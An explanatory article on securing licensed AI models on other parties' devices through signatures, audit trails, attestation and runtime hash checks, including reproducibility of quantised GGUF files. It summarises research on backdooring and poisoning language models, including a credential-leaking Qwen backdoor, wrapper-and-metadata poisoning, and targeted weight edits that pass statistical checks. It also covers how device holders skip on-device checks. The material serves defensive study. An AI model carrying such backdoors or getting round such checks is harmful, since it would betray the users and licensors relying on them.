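# Protecting licensed AI models on other people's hardware: signing, audit trails and runtime verification

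## Who controls a licensed model once it is on a device

An AI model is, for practical purposes, a file of weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run or alter the model. A company that sells access over the internet keeps the file on its own servers, but many models now run on phones, in browsers, in cars and on customers' servers. Local models keep the user's data on the device, respond faster and work without a connection. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on phones, weighs these advantages against the new risk of storing the file on a machine that the model's owner does not control. Owners protect the file partly by contract and partly by technical means such as digital signatures, encryption, hidden marks and secure hardware. They have two aims, which are easy to confuse: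 to detect or stop unauthorised changes to the model, and to prevent unauthorised copying of it.

Suppose a developer trains a translation model and licenses it to a firm that makes handheld translators. The developer is the licensor, which owns the model and permits others to use it on stated terms. The translator's chip is too small for the model, so the device maker quantises it, storing each weight in fewer bits. Using 4 bits instead of 16, for example, cuts the file to about a quarter of its size. The device maker puts the quantised model on 50,000 translators and sells them to a reseller, which adds its own brand and sells them to travellers. A traveller who buys one becomes the device holder, the person who physically controls the hardware.

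The developer owns the model but does not see what the device maker, the reseller or the traveller does with it. The device maker can do the most. It received the original weights, so it can read them all and make as many copies as it likes, and it has to change them to compress the model. The reseller has little reason to open the boxed translators, but if it does, it can install a different model before the sale and, unless something in the device prevents it, copy the compressed file. The traveller can do everything the reseller can, and has more time and no business relationship to lose.

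Cerence sells white-label voice assistants and language models to carmakers and their suppliers, according to edgar.tools' *Cerence Inc*, so the driver may never see Cerence's name. In a quarterly report, Cerence (2026) listed the accuracy of royalty reports among the factors that can make its results fluctuate. A licensor in that position depends partly on its customers to report what they owe.

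Apple and Google have a much larger arrangement. Apple said in June 2026 that models it had developed with Google would run on its devices and servers, as MacRumors reported in *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* (2026). The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access* reports that Apple has full access to Google's Gemini in its own data centres and can use Gemini's answers to train smaller models. The deal is an imperfect example of licensing, though, since the *Financial Times* described it as a cloud-computing contract, according to *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*.

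### What the licence forbids

Licences for software and models on other people's machines tend to contain the same few prohibitions. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a customer who installs OpenAI's software on its own systems may use it only there, may not modify, redistribute or sublicense it, and must delete every copy when the agreement ends. That clause covers software, packages and containers but does not mention model weights. NVIDIA's *Software and Model Evaluation License Agreement*, which does cover models, allows three months of internal testing, only on systems with NVIDIA processors, and prohibits distribution and any attempt to bypass encryption or digital rights management. But the licensee may create derivative models, a category broad enough to include a compressed copy, if the altered files carry a prominent notice of the change.

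App developers and consumers accept similar terms. Google's *ML Kit GenAI API Additional Terms of Service* prohibit developers whose apps use the small Gemini Nano model on Android phones from trying to extract or replicate the model, including its weights. Microsoft's services agreement prohibits users from trying to "determine and remove the weights of models" from their device, as quoted in Piracy Monitor's *Updated Services Agreement adds AI section, distances Microsoft from outside copyright issues*.

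In the translator's case, the device maker needs express permission to compress the model, the reseller has no right to replace it, and the traveller has no right to move it to a laptop. The licence gives the developer a claim against anyone who breaks it, but the developer has to find out about the breach first. NVIDIA can ask a licensee to confirm in writing that it has complied and to certify in writing that it has deleted the files, but a dishonest licensee can lie in both statements.

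### Changing a model and copying it

The technical measures start with the hash, a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from a file. Under SHA-256, a common formula, the word "hello" gives a 64-character string beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello", which differs by one bit, gives one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given file.

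A digital signature ties a hash to a named party. The developer keeps a private key secret and publishes the matching public key. It computes the hash of the weights file, signs the hash with the private key and sends the signature along with the file. The device maker computes the hash again on arrival and uses the public key to confirm that the developer vouched for exactly these bytes. (OpenSSF Model Signing is a specification that applies this method to AI models.)

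Comparing hashes works very well against modification. Researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a lasting backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. A tester could easily miss such a change, but comparing hashes would catch it as surely as it would a complete rewrite. Microsoft and NVIDIA explain why in guidance reported by Help Net Security: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves."

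The same signature does not prevent copying. If the traveller copies the file from the translator to a laptop, the copy is identical bit for bit, so its hash matches and its signature verifies. People who buy pirated copies can also use the signature to confirm that they have the genuine model.

Encryption at rest stops people from reading a model without the key, but it doesn't stop them from replacing it. The device stores the model file in scrambled form, so a thief who pulls the storage chip out of a translation device can't read the file without the key. But a reseller who wants to ship a different model doesn't need to read the old one. It can delete the scrambled file and install its own, and the device will run the substitute unless its software refuses unfamiliar files.

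A watermark is a hidden mark that lets an owner recognise a model or trace a copy. The developer might train its model to translate twenty nonsense phrases in twenty prearranged ways. A rival product that gives the same twenty translations almost certainly contains the developer's model, and if each device maker received a version with different phrases, the developer can also tell whose version was copied. These checks only work after the model has been copied. Checking the twenty phrases also tells the developer little about whether someone has altered the rest of the model's behaviour.

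Researchers have paid far more attention to the copying of on-device models than to their modification. In *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 44 papers that propose defences for models on phones and other small devices. They counted 27 that address theft of intellectual property and three that address the integrity of the model. A paper's or vendor's claim to "protect" an on-device model is therefore more likely to concern secrecy than tampering.

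### From release to execution

Each protection acts at a particular moment in the model's life, and an attacker can often simply wait for a different moment.

At release, the developer computes the hashes, signs them and usually embeds any watermark. The device maker then compresses the model, which changes almost every byte, so the developer's signature no longer matches the file in the translator. Someone has to vouch for the compressed version separately.

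At **delivery**, the recipient checks the signature to make sure that nobody swapped the file on a download server or on the way. Each update is a new delivery and needs its own check. On Android phones, for example, a system service called AICore both runs Gemini Nano and keeps it up to date, according to Google's *Gemini Nano*. Delivery is also where an audit trail usually begins. An audit trail is a record of who made, received, changed or used a model. The parties keep it so that someone can check it later, and they sometimes use a transparency log, a public list that nobody can edit unnoticed. For the translator, the trail might show the developer, the device maker and the reseller. It would not show a traveller who copies the file at home, because nobody would record the copy.

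The model file is most exposed in storage if the device maker left it unencrypted. Tsiatsikas and colleagues point out that anyone with physical access or privileged software access can then copy the whole model. Encryption at rest makes this much harder, but the translator has to decrypt the model to use it. If the translator works offline, the key must be somewhere inside the device.

At **loading**, a program reads the file, decrypts it if necessary and may check its hash. MMGuard, a research system for Android described by Huang and colleagues, checks the hash when the app starts and stops the app if the hash is wrong. It also ties the weights to a key that belongs to the app, so that a stolen copy gives poor predictions anywhere else. In the researchers' tests, MMGuard protected 37 of 43 apps and added an average of 449 milliseconds to start-up, an increase of 50 to 69%. Checking at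 loading shortens the check-to-use gap, the time between verifying a file and running it, during which someone can still change the file. The gap lasts years on a device that verifies its model only once, at the factory.

Model weights are usually readable once they are loaded into memory, even if the device encrypts them in storage. Huang and colleagues list several tools that recover encrypted models from memory. The main defence is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor isolated from the device's operating system. Phones already use one to check fingerprints, so the operating system receives only a yes or a no and never has access to the stored print. A translator could work the same way. Its ordinary software would send a sentence to the TEE and receive a translation, but could not read the weights. However, Arm's TrustZone, a common TEE on phones, does not by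 itself encrypt the contents of the memory chips, and Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe physical attacks that exploit this.

During execution, the owner may want to know what is running on the device. Attestation provides hardware-backed evidence of which software or model a machine has loaded. The developer's server might send the translator a random number. The translator's chip hashes the software it has loaded, uses a key built in by the manufacturer to sign the hash and the random number together, and sends back the result. The server compares the hash with the one it expects, and the random number prevents the device from replaying an old answer. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a design for very small devices that produces two attestations, one for the device and one for the model.

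Runtime verification means checking a model or its surroundings at loading and during use, not only at delivery. One experiment in the same review makes a good case for checking the surroundings too. Researchers compromised 81.56% of 320 Android apps by adding code that altered images before the model received them. They did not change the models, so a hash check on the model files would have passed every time.

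### When the recipient runs the check

Ordinary signing assumes that the recipient wants to check the file. The device maker wants the developer's real model, and the signature lets it detect whether a stranger has tampered with the download. If the check fails, the device maker throws the file away because using it would harm the device maker itself. The traveller has the same reason to check for tampering by the reseller.

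Now suppose the traveller who owns the translator wants to alter or copy the model. The check runs on the translator, so the traveller can replace the program that refuses to start after a failed check with one that skips the check, or run the weights with different software on another machine. Neither requires forging a signature or breaking the cryptography. Huang and colleagues list this as an open problem for systems like MMGuard, which create their credentials, verify the model's hash and recover its weights in code that the device holder can take apart and rebuild.

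Attestation helps because the hardware produces the evidence and the developer's server decides how to respond. This works only if the traveller cannot subvert the chip and the server can withhold something, such as a decryption key or the next update. Offline Model Guard, a research system in the survey by Huang and colleagues, checks the secure environment before it provides the encrypted model. If a translator already contains both the model and the key and never goes online, a failed attestation comes too late to stop it from using the model.

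Huang and colleagues consider three kinds of attacker: one who controls the model's inputs, one who controls the model file and one who controls the running process. They judge control of the inputs the least practical, since users normally supply their own. Attacks on the file are often more practical because the attacker can work on a copy installed on their own device. Attacks on the running process are also often more practical on the attacker's own device, but they are much harder on somebody else's phone. This is a problem for a licensor, because the traveller can buy a translator, take as long as necessary and ruin the device in the attempt. One successful attack may be enough, since all 50,000 units contain the same weights.

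Attackers can also modify a shipped model. An attack called DeepPayload, which needs the model but not its training data, inserted hidden triggers and succeeded against 54 of 116 Android apps, according to Tsiatsikas and colleagues. Phone software often treats models as read-only, but Huang and colleagues describe an attack, TYPHON, that gets round this by rebuilding the model in writable form. Rebuilding the model also lets an owner add a watermark, and THEMIS, a tool described by the same researchers, did this in 327 of 403 apps.

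Having the device does not guarantee that someone can extract the model. Some developers use their own encryption and software for running models, which Huang and colleagues say makes extraction far from trivial. They also note that most of the research concerns image classifiers. Only five of the defences that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed were mainly about large language models, all from 2024 and 2025, so there is least evidence about the kind of model that licensors now most want to put on devices.

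## What a signature proves about the models in NVIDIA's catalogue

Companies can download AI models from NVIDIA's catalogue, NGC, to run on their own machines. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes there since March 2025, which made it the first major model hub to do so, according to *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The signed models include a 131 GB copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. These customers are a favourable case for signing, since a company that downloads a model from NVIDIA normally wants the genuine one and has no reason to cheat its own check. Any limit on what a signature can establish for them therefore also applies to a translator in a traveller's pocket.

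NVIDIA's signatures follow the OpenSSF Model Signing format. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, made the format a formal specification in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that it handles models of any size and file type.

### From a folder of files to one signature

A model is usually a folder containing the weights (often split across several files), a configuration file that specifies how the software should assemble the model, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces the model processes. Changing any of these can change the output, so the publisher signs the folder as a unit.

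NVIDIA signs a model just before publishing it. The signing program hashes every file and lists each file's path and hash in a manifest. It then signs the manifest with the publisher's private key and saves the manifest and signature together in a small separate file, leaving the model files unchanged.

The customer downloads the model, the signature file and NVIDIA's certificate, which contains the public key. The checking program uses the key to confirm that NVIDIA signed the manifest, then hashes every file again and compares the results with those in the manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) shows that deleting the configuration file from a small signed IBM Granite model causes the check to report a mismatch, even though every weight is intact.

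A single signature over the whole list rules out mixing files from different releases. Red Hat points out that people could do this if the publisher signed each file separately. With separate signatures, the translator might end up with March's weights and June's vocabulary, both genuine, and produce nonsense.

NVIDIA instructs customers to download the model, signature and certificate from its servers. An attacker who controlled all three downloads could replace them together, so a careful customer gets the certificate once, through a channel they trust, and keeps it. NVIDIA also recommends checking the hash of the verification program, which is sensible because a fake program could report success every time.

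### Whose key it is

The customer needs some reason to believe that the public key is NVIDIA's. The specification lets the publisher choose how to provide one.

The simplest choice is a bare key. The developer of the translation model could hand its public key to the device maker at a meeting, and the device maker would know whose key it was, but a stranger who found the key would not. A certificate states which party a public key belongs to, and an organisation that both sides trust normally signs it. A publisher can also sign its own certificate, but many companies' security policies discourage this because the publisher is vouching for itself. NVIDIA has its customers check models against an NVIDIA certificate.

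Bare keys and ordinary certificates often stay in use for months or years. A thief who copies the private key can sign malicious models in the owner's name until the owner notices and warns everybody.

Sigstore, an open-source signing project, avoids keeping a key for that long. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as Google or GitHub. The signing program creates a new key pair in memory and never writes the private key to disk. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, then issues a certificate that links the public key to the account and is valid only long enough to sign one model. The program signs the manifest and records the signature and certificate in a public transparency log. Sigstore's *Security model* explains that the signature remains valid after the certificate expires because the log entry shows that the signing took place before then.

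IBM signs its Granite models this way and tells users to confirm that the signer was granite.preview@ibm.com. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends the method for every model, partly because a rogue employee who signs a model in the company's name leaves an entry in the public log.

Sigstore publishes a list of what it does not guarantee. If an attacker takes over a publisher's account or its login provider, Fulcio might issue the attacker a certificate. If an attacker takes over Fulcio, it might issue certificates in other people's names. Sigstore says such a certificate is useless until it appears in the log, where the owner of the named account can spot it. But Fulcio does not monitor the log for account owners, so misuse may go undetected if no third party does. Even with good monitoring, a malicious model will probably pass verification if a customer downloads it an hour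 after the attacker signs it.

One reason for licensors to hesitate is that a public log can reveal that a company has prepared a new model, and when, even though the log contains no weights. The specification also allows private Sigstore installations and ordinary certificates, which avoid this. A harder problem is that an offline translator won't receive notice if the developer later disowns the certificate, although it can still check the log entry using the proof included in the signature file.

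### A model of three files

Suppose the developer publishes an absurdly small translation model, with one character in each file. The manifest would list these hashes:

| File | Content | SHA-256 hash begins |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 6b86b273 |
| Settings | 2 | d4735e3a |
| Vocabulary | 3 | 4e074085 |

If a reseller changes the weight from 1 to 0, the hash of the weights file begins with 5feceb66 and the check fails. The reseller could put the new hash in the manifest, but then the developer's signature on the manifest would no longer verify. The reseller could also sign the new manifest with its own key, and that signature would be valid, so the check has to require the developer's signature specifically. IBM's instruction to look for a particular address meets this requirement.

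Suppose the developer leaves the settings file out of the manifest, perhaps expecting device makers to edit it. If the device maker's policy is strict, the folder fails the check because it contains an unlisted file. IBM warns users to make sure they have not added, removed or modified any files before they check a Granite model. If the policy is lenient, the check skips the settings file, and anyone can change the 2 to a 9 without causing a failure. According to Sigstore's documentation, the signing tool skips only files related to Git, a version-tracking system, unless the signer excludes others. The signer is supposed to exclude only files that don't affect the model's behaviour or that it won't distribute, but it can misjudge this.

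A signature check will accept an older version of a model. If version 1 translates some medical terms wrongly and version 2 fixes them, a reseller can replace the whole folder with version 1 and its original signature, and the check will succeed because the developer did sign version 1. To catch the swap, the translator could store the number of the newest version it has accepted and refuse anything lower, or it could accept only a manifest with a particular hash. The signature format has an optional section for details such as a version number, but when Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues introduced the specification, they described support for it as still to come. With a Sigstore signature, the translator could also refuse anything signed before a certain date. None of these rules will stop a reseller who can reset the stored number or date.

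Finally, the traveller copies the complete folder to a laptop. Every hash matches and the signature verifies. No signature policy can detect the copying, because the copy and the original contain the same bytes.

### These bytes, from this signer

A successful check therefore proves only that the files the program read match a list signed with a particular key, and that the certificate or login connects that key to a name. For the Llama model in NVIDIA's catalogue, the name is NVIDIA's, so the signature shows that NVIDIA published these files. It contains no statement from Meta, which trained the model, so the customer relies on NVIDIA to have obtained the right weights.

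Some of NVIDIA's own Nemotron models started from base weights made by Alibaba, according to public documentation cited in *Models Don't Have Passports*, a study of how models descend from one another. A customer who wanted to avoid Alibaba's weights could not tell from a valid NVIDIA signature whether a model started from them.

The signature also doesn't show that anyone checked it. NGC displays a "Signed" badge beside each signed model, but the badge applies to the catalogue's copy, and a file can change during download or on the customer's disk. With Sigstore, users decide whether to verify a download themselves or trust the hub. A licensor that wants to know whether its customers checked the signature would need a separate record of those checks, and would have to trust that record.

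A valid signature also doesn't show that the model behaves well, that the machine is running the bytes that passed the check, or that nobody has copied the model. Researchers have made some progress on the first two problems.

### Templates that nobody signed

Applications usually add text to a user's words before sending them to a language model. A translation app might put "Translate this into French:" in front of what the user says, and tidy up the answer before displaying it. The code that does this is called a wrapper, and it often reads its options from a separate settings file, called metadata. Both are small text files that developers copy and edit freely.

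Arif, Lou and Zheng's *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (August 2026) showed that an attacker can use a model's wrapper and metadata files to change what users see while the weights remain intact. The attacker needs a developer to adopt the altered files, for example by copying a demonstration project, but does not need access to the weights, the training data or the server that runs the model. The researchers made the change depend on a match between the two files, so neither file revealed the attack by itself. Their demonstration ran on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, without triggering a security warning.

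Arif and colleagues tested fifteen models and kept the effects harmless, mostly a visible banner or an added disclaimer. In the five models of the main test, the altered output appeared in 91 to 100% of cases with no defence, and in 75 to 82% with a signature that covered the model but not the wrapper or metadata. The signature probably didn't cause the drop, since it didn't cover the altered files. When the altered output didn't appear, the researchers attribute this to the formatting, parsing and filtering of the output, and report that the hidden trigger worked every time.

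An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss the change, because accuracy on a sentiment classification test fell only from 91.3% to 90.8%. The subtler manipulations were less reliable. An attempt to reorder recommendations worked in about 17% of cases and one to reorder sources in about 0.5%, largely because few answers contained a list to reorder.

Arif and colleagues recommend signing the whole bundle, including the wrapper and metadata, and checking the signature when the model runs. This blocks the attack because any edit to a signed file changes its hash. They add that people who share models on open hubs rarely do this, because they treat templates and settings as editable. For applications whose wrappers must stay editable, they built a filter that compares the running wrapper with a trusted copy and stops the program if anything other than spacing or comments has changed.

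The remedy works only if the recipient again insists on the right signer, because an attacker who republishes an altered bundle can sign all of it. The right signer isn't always obvious. NVIDIA's manifest covers the configuration and tokenizer files in its own folder, but it can't cover a template that the device maker writes afterwards. For the translator to check everything it runs, the device maker has to sign the finished package.

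### Between the check and the run

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking a model's signature each time someone uses the model: when it arrives at a hub, when a company chooses it for an application, and when another developer builds on it. Each check still leaves a gap between checking the model and using it.

On a typical server, the main processor reads the model from storage, hashes it and sends the weights to a GPU, the chip that does most of the model's calculations. An attacker who can write to the GPU's memory, or interfere with the connection between the two chips, can change the weights after the processor has checked them, so the GPU may use weights that don't match the hash. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs propose hashing the weights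 on the GPU itself, which they argue would remove the vulnerable step and save a lot of time.

The speed of a check matters because people skip slow ones or reuse old results. Spoczynski and Melara write that a processor can take several minutes to hash a 100 GB model, and that their method reduces this to seconds. Elsewhere in the paper they estimate that 10,000 models of 50 GB each would take 50 to 100 hours, or only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB. The actual time depends heavily on the processor and the hash algorithm.

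*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) presents and tests a system of the same name that hashes a model after it has been loaded into the GPU's memory. Files are usually hashed from beginning to end, which would leave most of the GPU idle, so Sentry splits the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes many of them at once. It then combines the hashes in pairs, repeats this until one hash remains, and compares that hash with the one the publisher signed. The largest model tested, GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion parameters and occupies 8.6 GB, so it yields about a million blocks and needs about 20 rounds of pairing.

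A processor takes up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, depending on the hash function. On an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, Sentry's fastest method was between 11 and 269 times as fast as a 64-core AMD processor. The top figure somewhat overstates the system's advantage because it comes from SHA-3, which runs slowly on ordinary processors. With SHA-256, which many processors have special instructions for, the method was at most 30 times as fast on the same GPU and up to about 52 times as fast on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Part of the gain presumably comes from hashing many blocks at once, which a 64-core processor could also do. Still, even a 30-fold gain makes it realistic to check a model every time it loads. The fastest method also needed only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL.

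Sentry protects against changes made before the weights reach the GPU, whether on a hub, in transit or on the user's disk. Gan and Ghodsi cite the case of an intern who sabotaged AI models inside ByteDance, TikTok's owner. A company that checks its stored models before every run has a good chance of catching an insider who alters them. But Sentry relies on the person running the check to be honest, and it doesn't cover changes made in the GPU's memory afterwards. The traveller can't be trusted to run the check honestly, and a handheld translator is unlikely to contain the kind of NVIDIA GPU that Sentry requires.

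Intel proposes going further by running the check inside a trust domain, a virtual machine that the processor isolates from the rest of the server, including the software that manages it. A later extension, TDX Connect, would extend this protection to the GPU. The hardware could then produce evidence that the check had run properly. In 2025, however, Spoczynski and Melara listed only the faster hashing and the link to PyTorch, a common AI framework, as available. They listed hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification under the future extension.

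A diagram in the paper also shows no gap between check and use in the new design, while the conclusion says that the design reduces the gap. The conclusion's claim is safer, because the paper's own list of threats includes software bugs that let an attacker overwrite weights in GPU memory after verification. Hashing on the GPU doesn't stop that unless the system repeats the check. One of the paper's examples repeats it every 30 seconds, which would still leave an attacker up to 30 seconds between checks.

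### Provenance before behaviour

A model may still be bad even if its signer, files and timing all check out. People who work on software security disagree about how much weight to give a model's origin.

Microsoft and NVIDIA have issued joint guidance for companies that run models with published weights. Scovetta (2026) announced it for Microsoft in October 2026 in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. Help Net Security reports that the guidance advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior", which means confirming that they have the file the developer published before testing what it does. If a model has no signature, the company should record its integrity as an open risk. Google (2025) had similarly argued that signing could prevent most of the ways attackers compromise a model between training and use.

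A recent experiment supports them. ProjectDiscovery, a security company, used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in a copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the model was working as a coding assistant and encountered its trigger, it leaked the project's credentials. The researchers thought almost none of the tools companies now run would detect it. But as with the Pillar Security backdoor, a company could detect the altered copy by comparing hashes if it had a signed manifest from Alibaba.

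Help Net Security's *Why SBOMs, signing, and provenance still don’t tell you*, an opinion article from July 2026, makes the opposing case about software in general. (An SBOM lists the components of a program.) Attackers can compromise a trusted supplier's update, and the supplier then signs the malicious version. The article accepts a signature as a reasonable first filter but calls it a dangerous final decision. It recommends that companies examine what a program could do, including which files it could change and which passwords it could read, before they run it.

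This objection has some force for models. F5 Labs, a security research group, notes that developers of open-weight models mostly don't disclose their training data and that nobody guarantees the integrity of the training process. If an attacker plants a backdoor during training, the backdoored model will still carry the publisher's valid signature. But the alternative, examining the model itself, is weaker for models than for ordinary programs. An analyst can often see from a program's code that it opens a password file, but nobody can yet reliably find a backdoor by reading billions of weights. Testing can miss one too, because backdoored models appear normal in most cases, as Microsoft notes in its research on a scanner for them.

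The two companies behind the guidance do both. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*, on 1 December 2026 NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools it developed with Microsoft and other partners for testing and reducing risks in models' behaviour. The order the companies recommend seems right because a test result applies only to the file tested. A company that tests a model without recording its hashes can't show later that it deployed the same one.

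How useful a signature is also depends on what someone already knows about the model. The developer of the translation model trained it and has presumably tested it, so it mainly needs to know whether the translators still run that model. A device maker that downloads a stranger's model knows much less about it, and can use a valid signature to identify whom to blame if the model turns out to be harmful.

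## Why a signature does not carry over to a quantised model

The developer's signature on the 16-bit translation model fails on the device maker's 4-bit version, even if the device maker made no mistakes. People who run language models on their own computers usually have the same problem, because they download a compressed copy, often made by a stranger. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) asked whether an outsider could at least confirm that such a file came from the claimed weights. They studied GGUF, a file format for compressed models run with the open-source program llama.cpp.

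### Rounding four weights

Quantisation replaces each weight with a small whole number, called a code, and stores one scale for each block of weights. Multiplying a code by its block's scale gives roughly the original weight. The table shows a block of four weights with two possible scales.

| Original weight | Code at scale 0.05 | Restored weight | Code at scale 0.06 | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
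| 0.31 | 6 | 0.30 | 5 | 0.30 |
| −0.12 | −2 | −0.10 | −2 | −0.12 |
| 0.07 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 0.26 | 5 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.24 |

The quantising program tries several scales and keeps the one with the smallest error. If it measures error by adding up the squared errors, a scale of 0.05 gives 0.0010 and a scale of 0.06 gives 0.0006, so it chooses 0.06. Real GGUF files are made the same way, but with the weights grouped in sets of 256.

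Some weights affect the model's answers more than others. The person compressing the model can find out which by running it over sample text and saving the statistics in a calibration file. The program then counts errors in the important weights more heavily. If the fourth weight above counts ten times as much as the others, the totals become 0.0019 and 0.0042, and the program chooses 0.05 instead. The scale and two of the four codes change, although the original weights are the same.

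Liu and Tsai write the whole process as Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E). Q is the quantised file and W is the full-precision weights. θ is the recipe, which sets how many bits each part of the model gets. C is the calibration data, and M covers the other components, such as the tokenizer and chat template. E is the build environment: the version of the quantising program, the compiler used to build it, the type of processor and the arithmetic settings.

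The developer's signature on W fixes only the first of these inputs. Two honest device makers could start from the same signed weights, choose different recipes and produce different files. A customer can't tell from the signature which of the two to accept, or whether to accept a third file from somebody else.

The build environment matters because computers round the results of their arithmetic, and compilers differ in when the rounding happens. Suppose a machine keeps only two significant digits and computes 1.3 × 1.3 − 1.6. If it rounds the product first, 1.69 becomes 1.7 and the answer is 0.1. If it fuses the multiplication and subtraction into one step and rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.09. Real processors keep many more digits, but when two scales are almost equally good, a tiny difference can decide which one the program picks.

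To test this, Liu and Tsai quantised one 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on an Apple computer with an Arm processor and on a Linux computer with an x86 processor, the type in most PCs. They used the same release of llama.cpp and the same four quantisation types on both. Each machine produced identical files in ten repeated runs, so the process isn't random. But the two machines' files differed for three of the four types. When they rebuilt llama.cpp with a compiler setting that forbids fused steps, the files matched for all four types.

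The setting has little effect on model quality. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06%, an increase the researchers could not distinguish from zero. They measured this for only one model, one quantisation type and one collection of text. An outside developer had already found the cause and proposed the setting to the llama.cpp project in July 2026, but it was not yet the default in September.

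### What publishers disclose

Software distributions have faced a similar problem for years. Anyone can read the source code of an open-source program, but most people install a ready-made binary and must trust that it was built from that source. The reproducible-builds movement lets independent parties check this by compiling the source again. If they get the same bytes, the binary was built from that source. In continuous tests of one release of Debian, a Linux distribution, more than 96% of packages rebuild identically, according to figures that Liu and Tsai cite. In May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that the project would keep new packages that can't be reproduced out of "testing", the collection that becomes its next release.

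Liu and Tsai looked for the equivalent in quantised models. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, excluded two that contained no GGUF weights, and examined one file from each of the other 198. They checked whether a stranger could obtain the full-precision weights and the calibration data, and whether the publisher had recorded the quantising program's version and the build environment. No repository met all the conditions.

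The GGUF format partly explains this result. It has no standard field for the build environment, so no file could have passed on its metadata alone. The researchers therefore also searched the model cards, the pages where publishers describe their models. Nineteen cards listed the llama.cpp release, 18 of them from two publishers. No card listed the compiler, the processor used for quantising or the arithmetic setting.

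Weights and calibration data were much easier to find, and 148 of the 198 repositories had obtainable sources for both. That count is generous because it includes public weights for whatever base model a repository names. If somebody fine-tuned the base model before quantising it, those are the wrong weights. Counting only repositories that themselves contain a full-precision file lowers the number to 111.

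The figure of 0 out of 198 measures what publishers disclose, not whether anyone can reproduce the files. Someone can guess the missing settings by trying likely ones until the hashes match. Liu and Tsai did this for at least three of the 198 and didn't try the rest, so the number of reproducible files could be far higher.

### Rebuilding eight files

For the rebuilding trial, the researchers chose four repositories of Qwen models from a publisher that discloses more than most, providing its own full-precision weights and calibration files and naming the llama.cpp release. They tried to reproduce one 4-bit and one 8-bit file from each repository. With only the information in the model cards, they reproduced one of the eight files, an 8-bit one.

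The cards omitted the full quantisation recipe and the compiler's arithmetic setting. A card might give the type as "Q4_K_M", a standard 4-bit preset, when the publisher had kept some parts of the model at higher precision. The exact choices are in the header of the finished file, but the standard preset doesn't reproduce them.

With both supplied, Liu and Tsai matched seven of the eight files on an x86 machine. Similarly, the 4-bit file of an IBM Granite model matched in 263 of 363 tensors (the arrays that hold a model's weights) with the card's information alone, and in all 363 with the full recipe.

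The eighth Qwen file came from an older release of llama.cpp, which adapts the quantising code to the processor of the machine that compiles it. The researchers tried six configurations but never found the publisher's settings. The best configuration matched only 170 of 339 tensors.

On an Arm machine, five of the eight files matched. Two of the three mismatches were harmless. The two kinds of processor store different codes for blocks that contain only zeros, so the models have different hashes even though they are numerically identical.

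The calibration file caused a separate problem. The researchers tried to recompute the publisher's file by running one of the models over the same sample text. None of the 186 entries matched exactly, although the typical difference was only about 0.0055%. Quantising the model with their own file instead of the publisher's changed 141 of 335 tensors. A publisher therefore has to provide the calibration file itself, not just name the sample text.

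The trial covered five repositories from one publisher, four of them containing Qwen models, so it can't show how often this would work across the site. It also covered only llama.cpp's quantisation, which runs on ordinary processors. Methods that run on GPUs may not give repeatable results. But little information was missing, and the publisher must have had it when it made the files. The maker of the handheld translators could write this information down in a few minutes on the day it compresses the model, while two years later its engineers may no longer know which compiler they used.

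### Hiding among honest differences

Suppose the developer compresses its own weights to check the device maker's work, and a small fraction of them differ from those in the translators' file. The device maker might have used a different compiler or tampered with the model. The developer can't settle the question by stripping out the innocent differences, because the differences are in the weights themselves. Debian can often do this because many of the stray differences between its builds are timestamps and folder names.

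Liu and Tsai tried to tell the two explanations apart by the size of the changes. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, switching the arithmetic setting changed 0.22% of the weights, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. An attacker who moves a code up or down by one changes the weight by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly twenty times as much. They therefore counted only the weights that moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations.

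Even without tampering, up to 0.19% of the weights differed by this measure across five pairs of environments. A verifier who doesn't know which environment produced the file has to allow that much variation, and an attacker can use the allowance. In tests, the method caught every random alteration of at least 0.2% of the weights. Below that, about two million edits could pass as honest variation among the 1.1 billion weights examined. The allowance falls to about 200,000 edits if the verifier knows the pair of environments, and grows if it has to cover more environments than these five pairs.

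Random edits are also easier to detect than targeted ones. Liu and Tsai made a small set of edits chosen for their effect, and none of their three statistical checks flagged them. In two of three trials, the edits changed the model's next word. One altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". A statistical check can therefore raise suspicion, but passing it does not guarantee that a file has not been tampered with. This matters especially for a translation model, because one wrong word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

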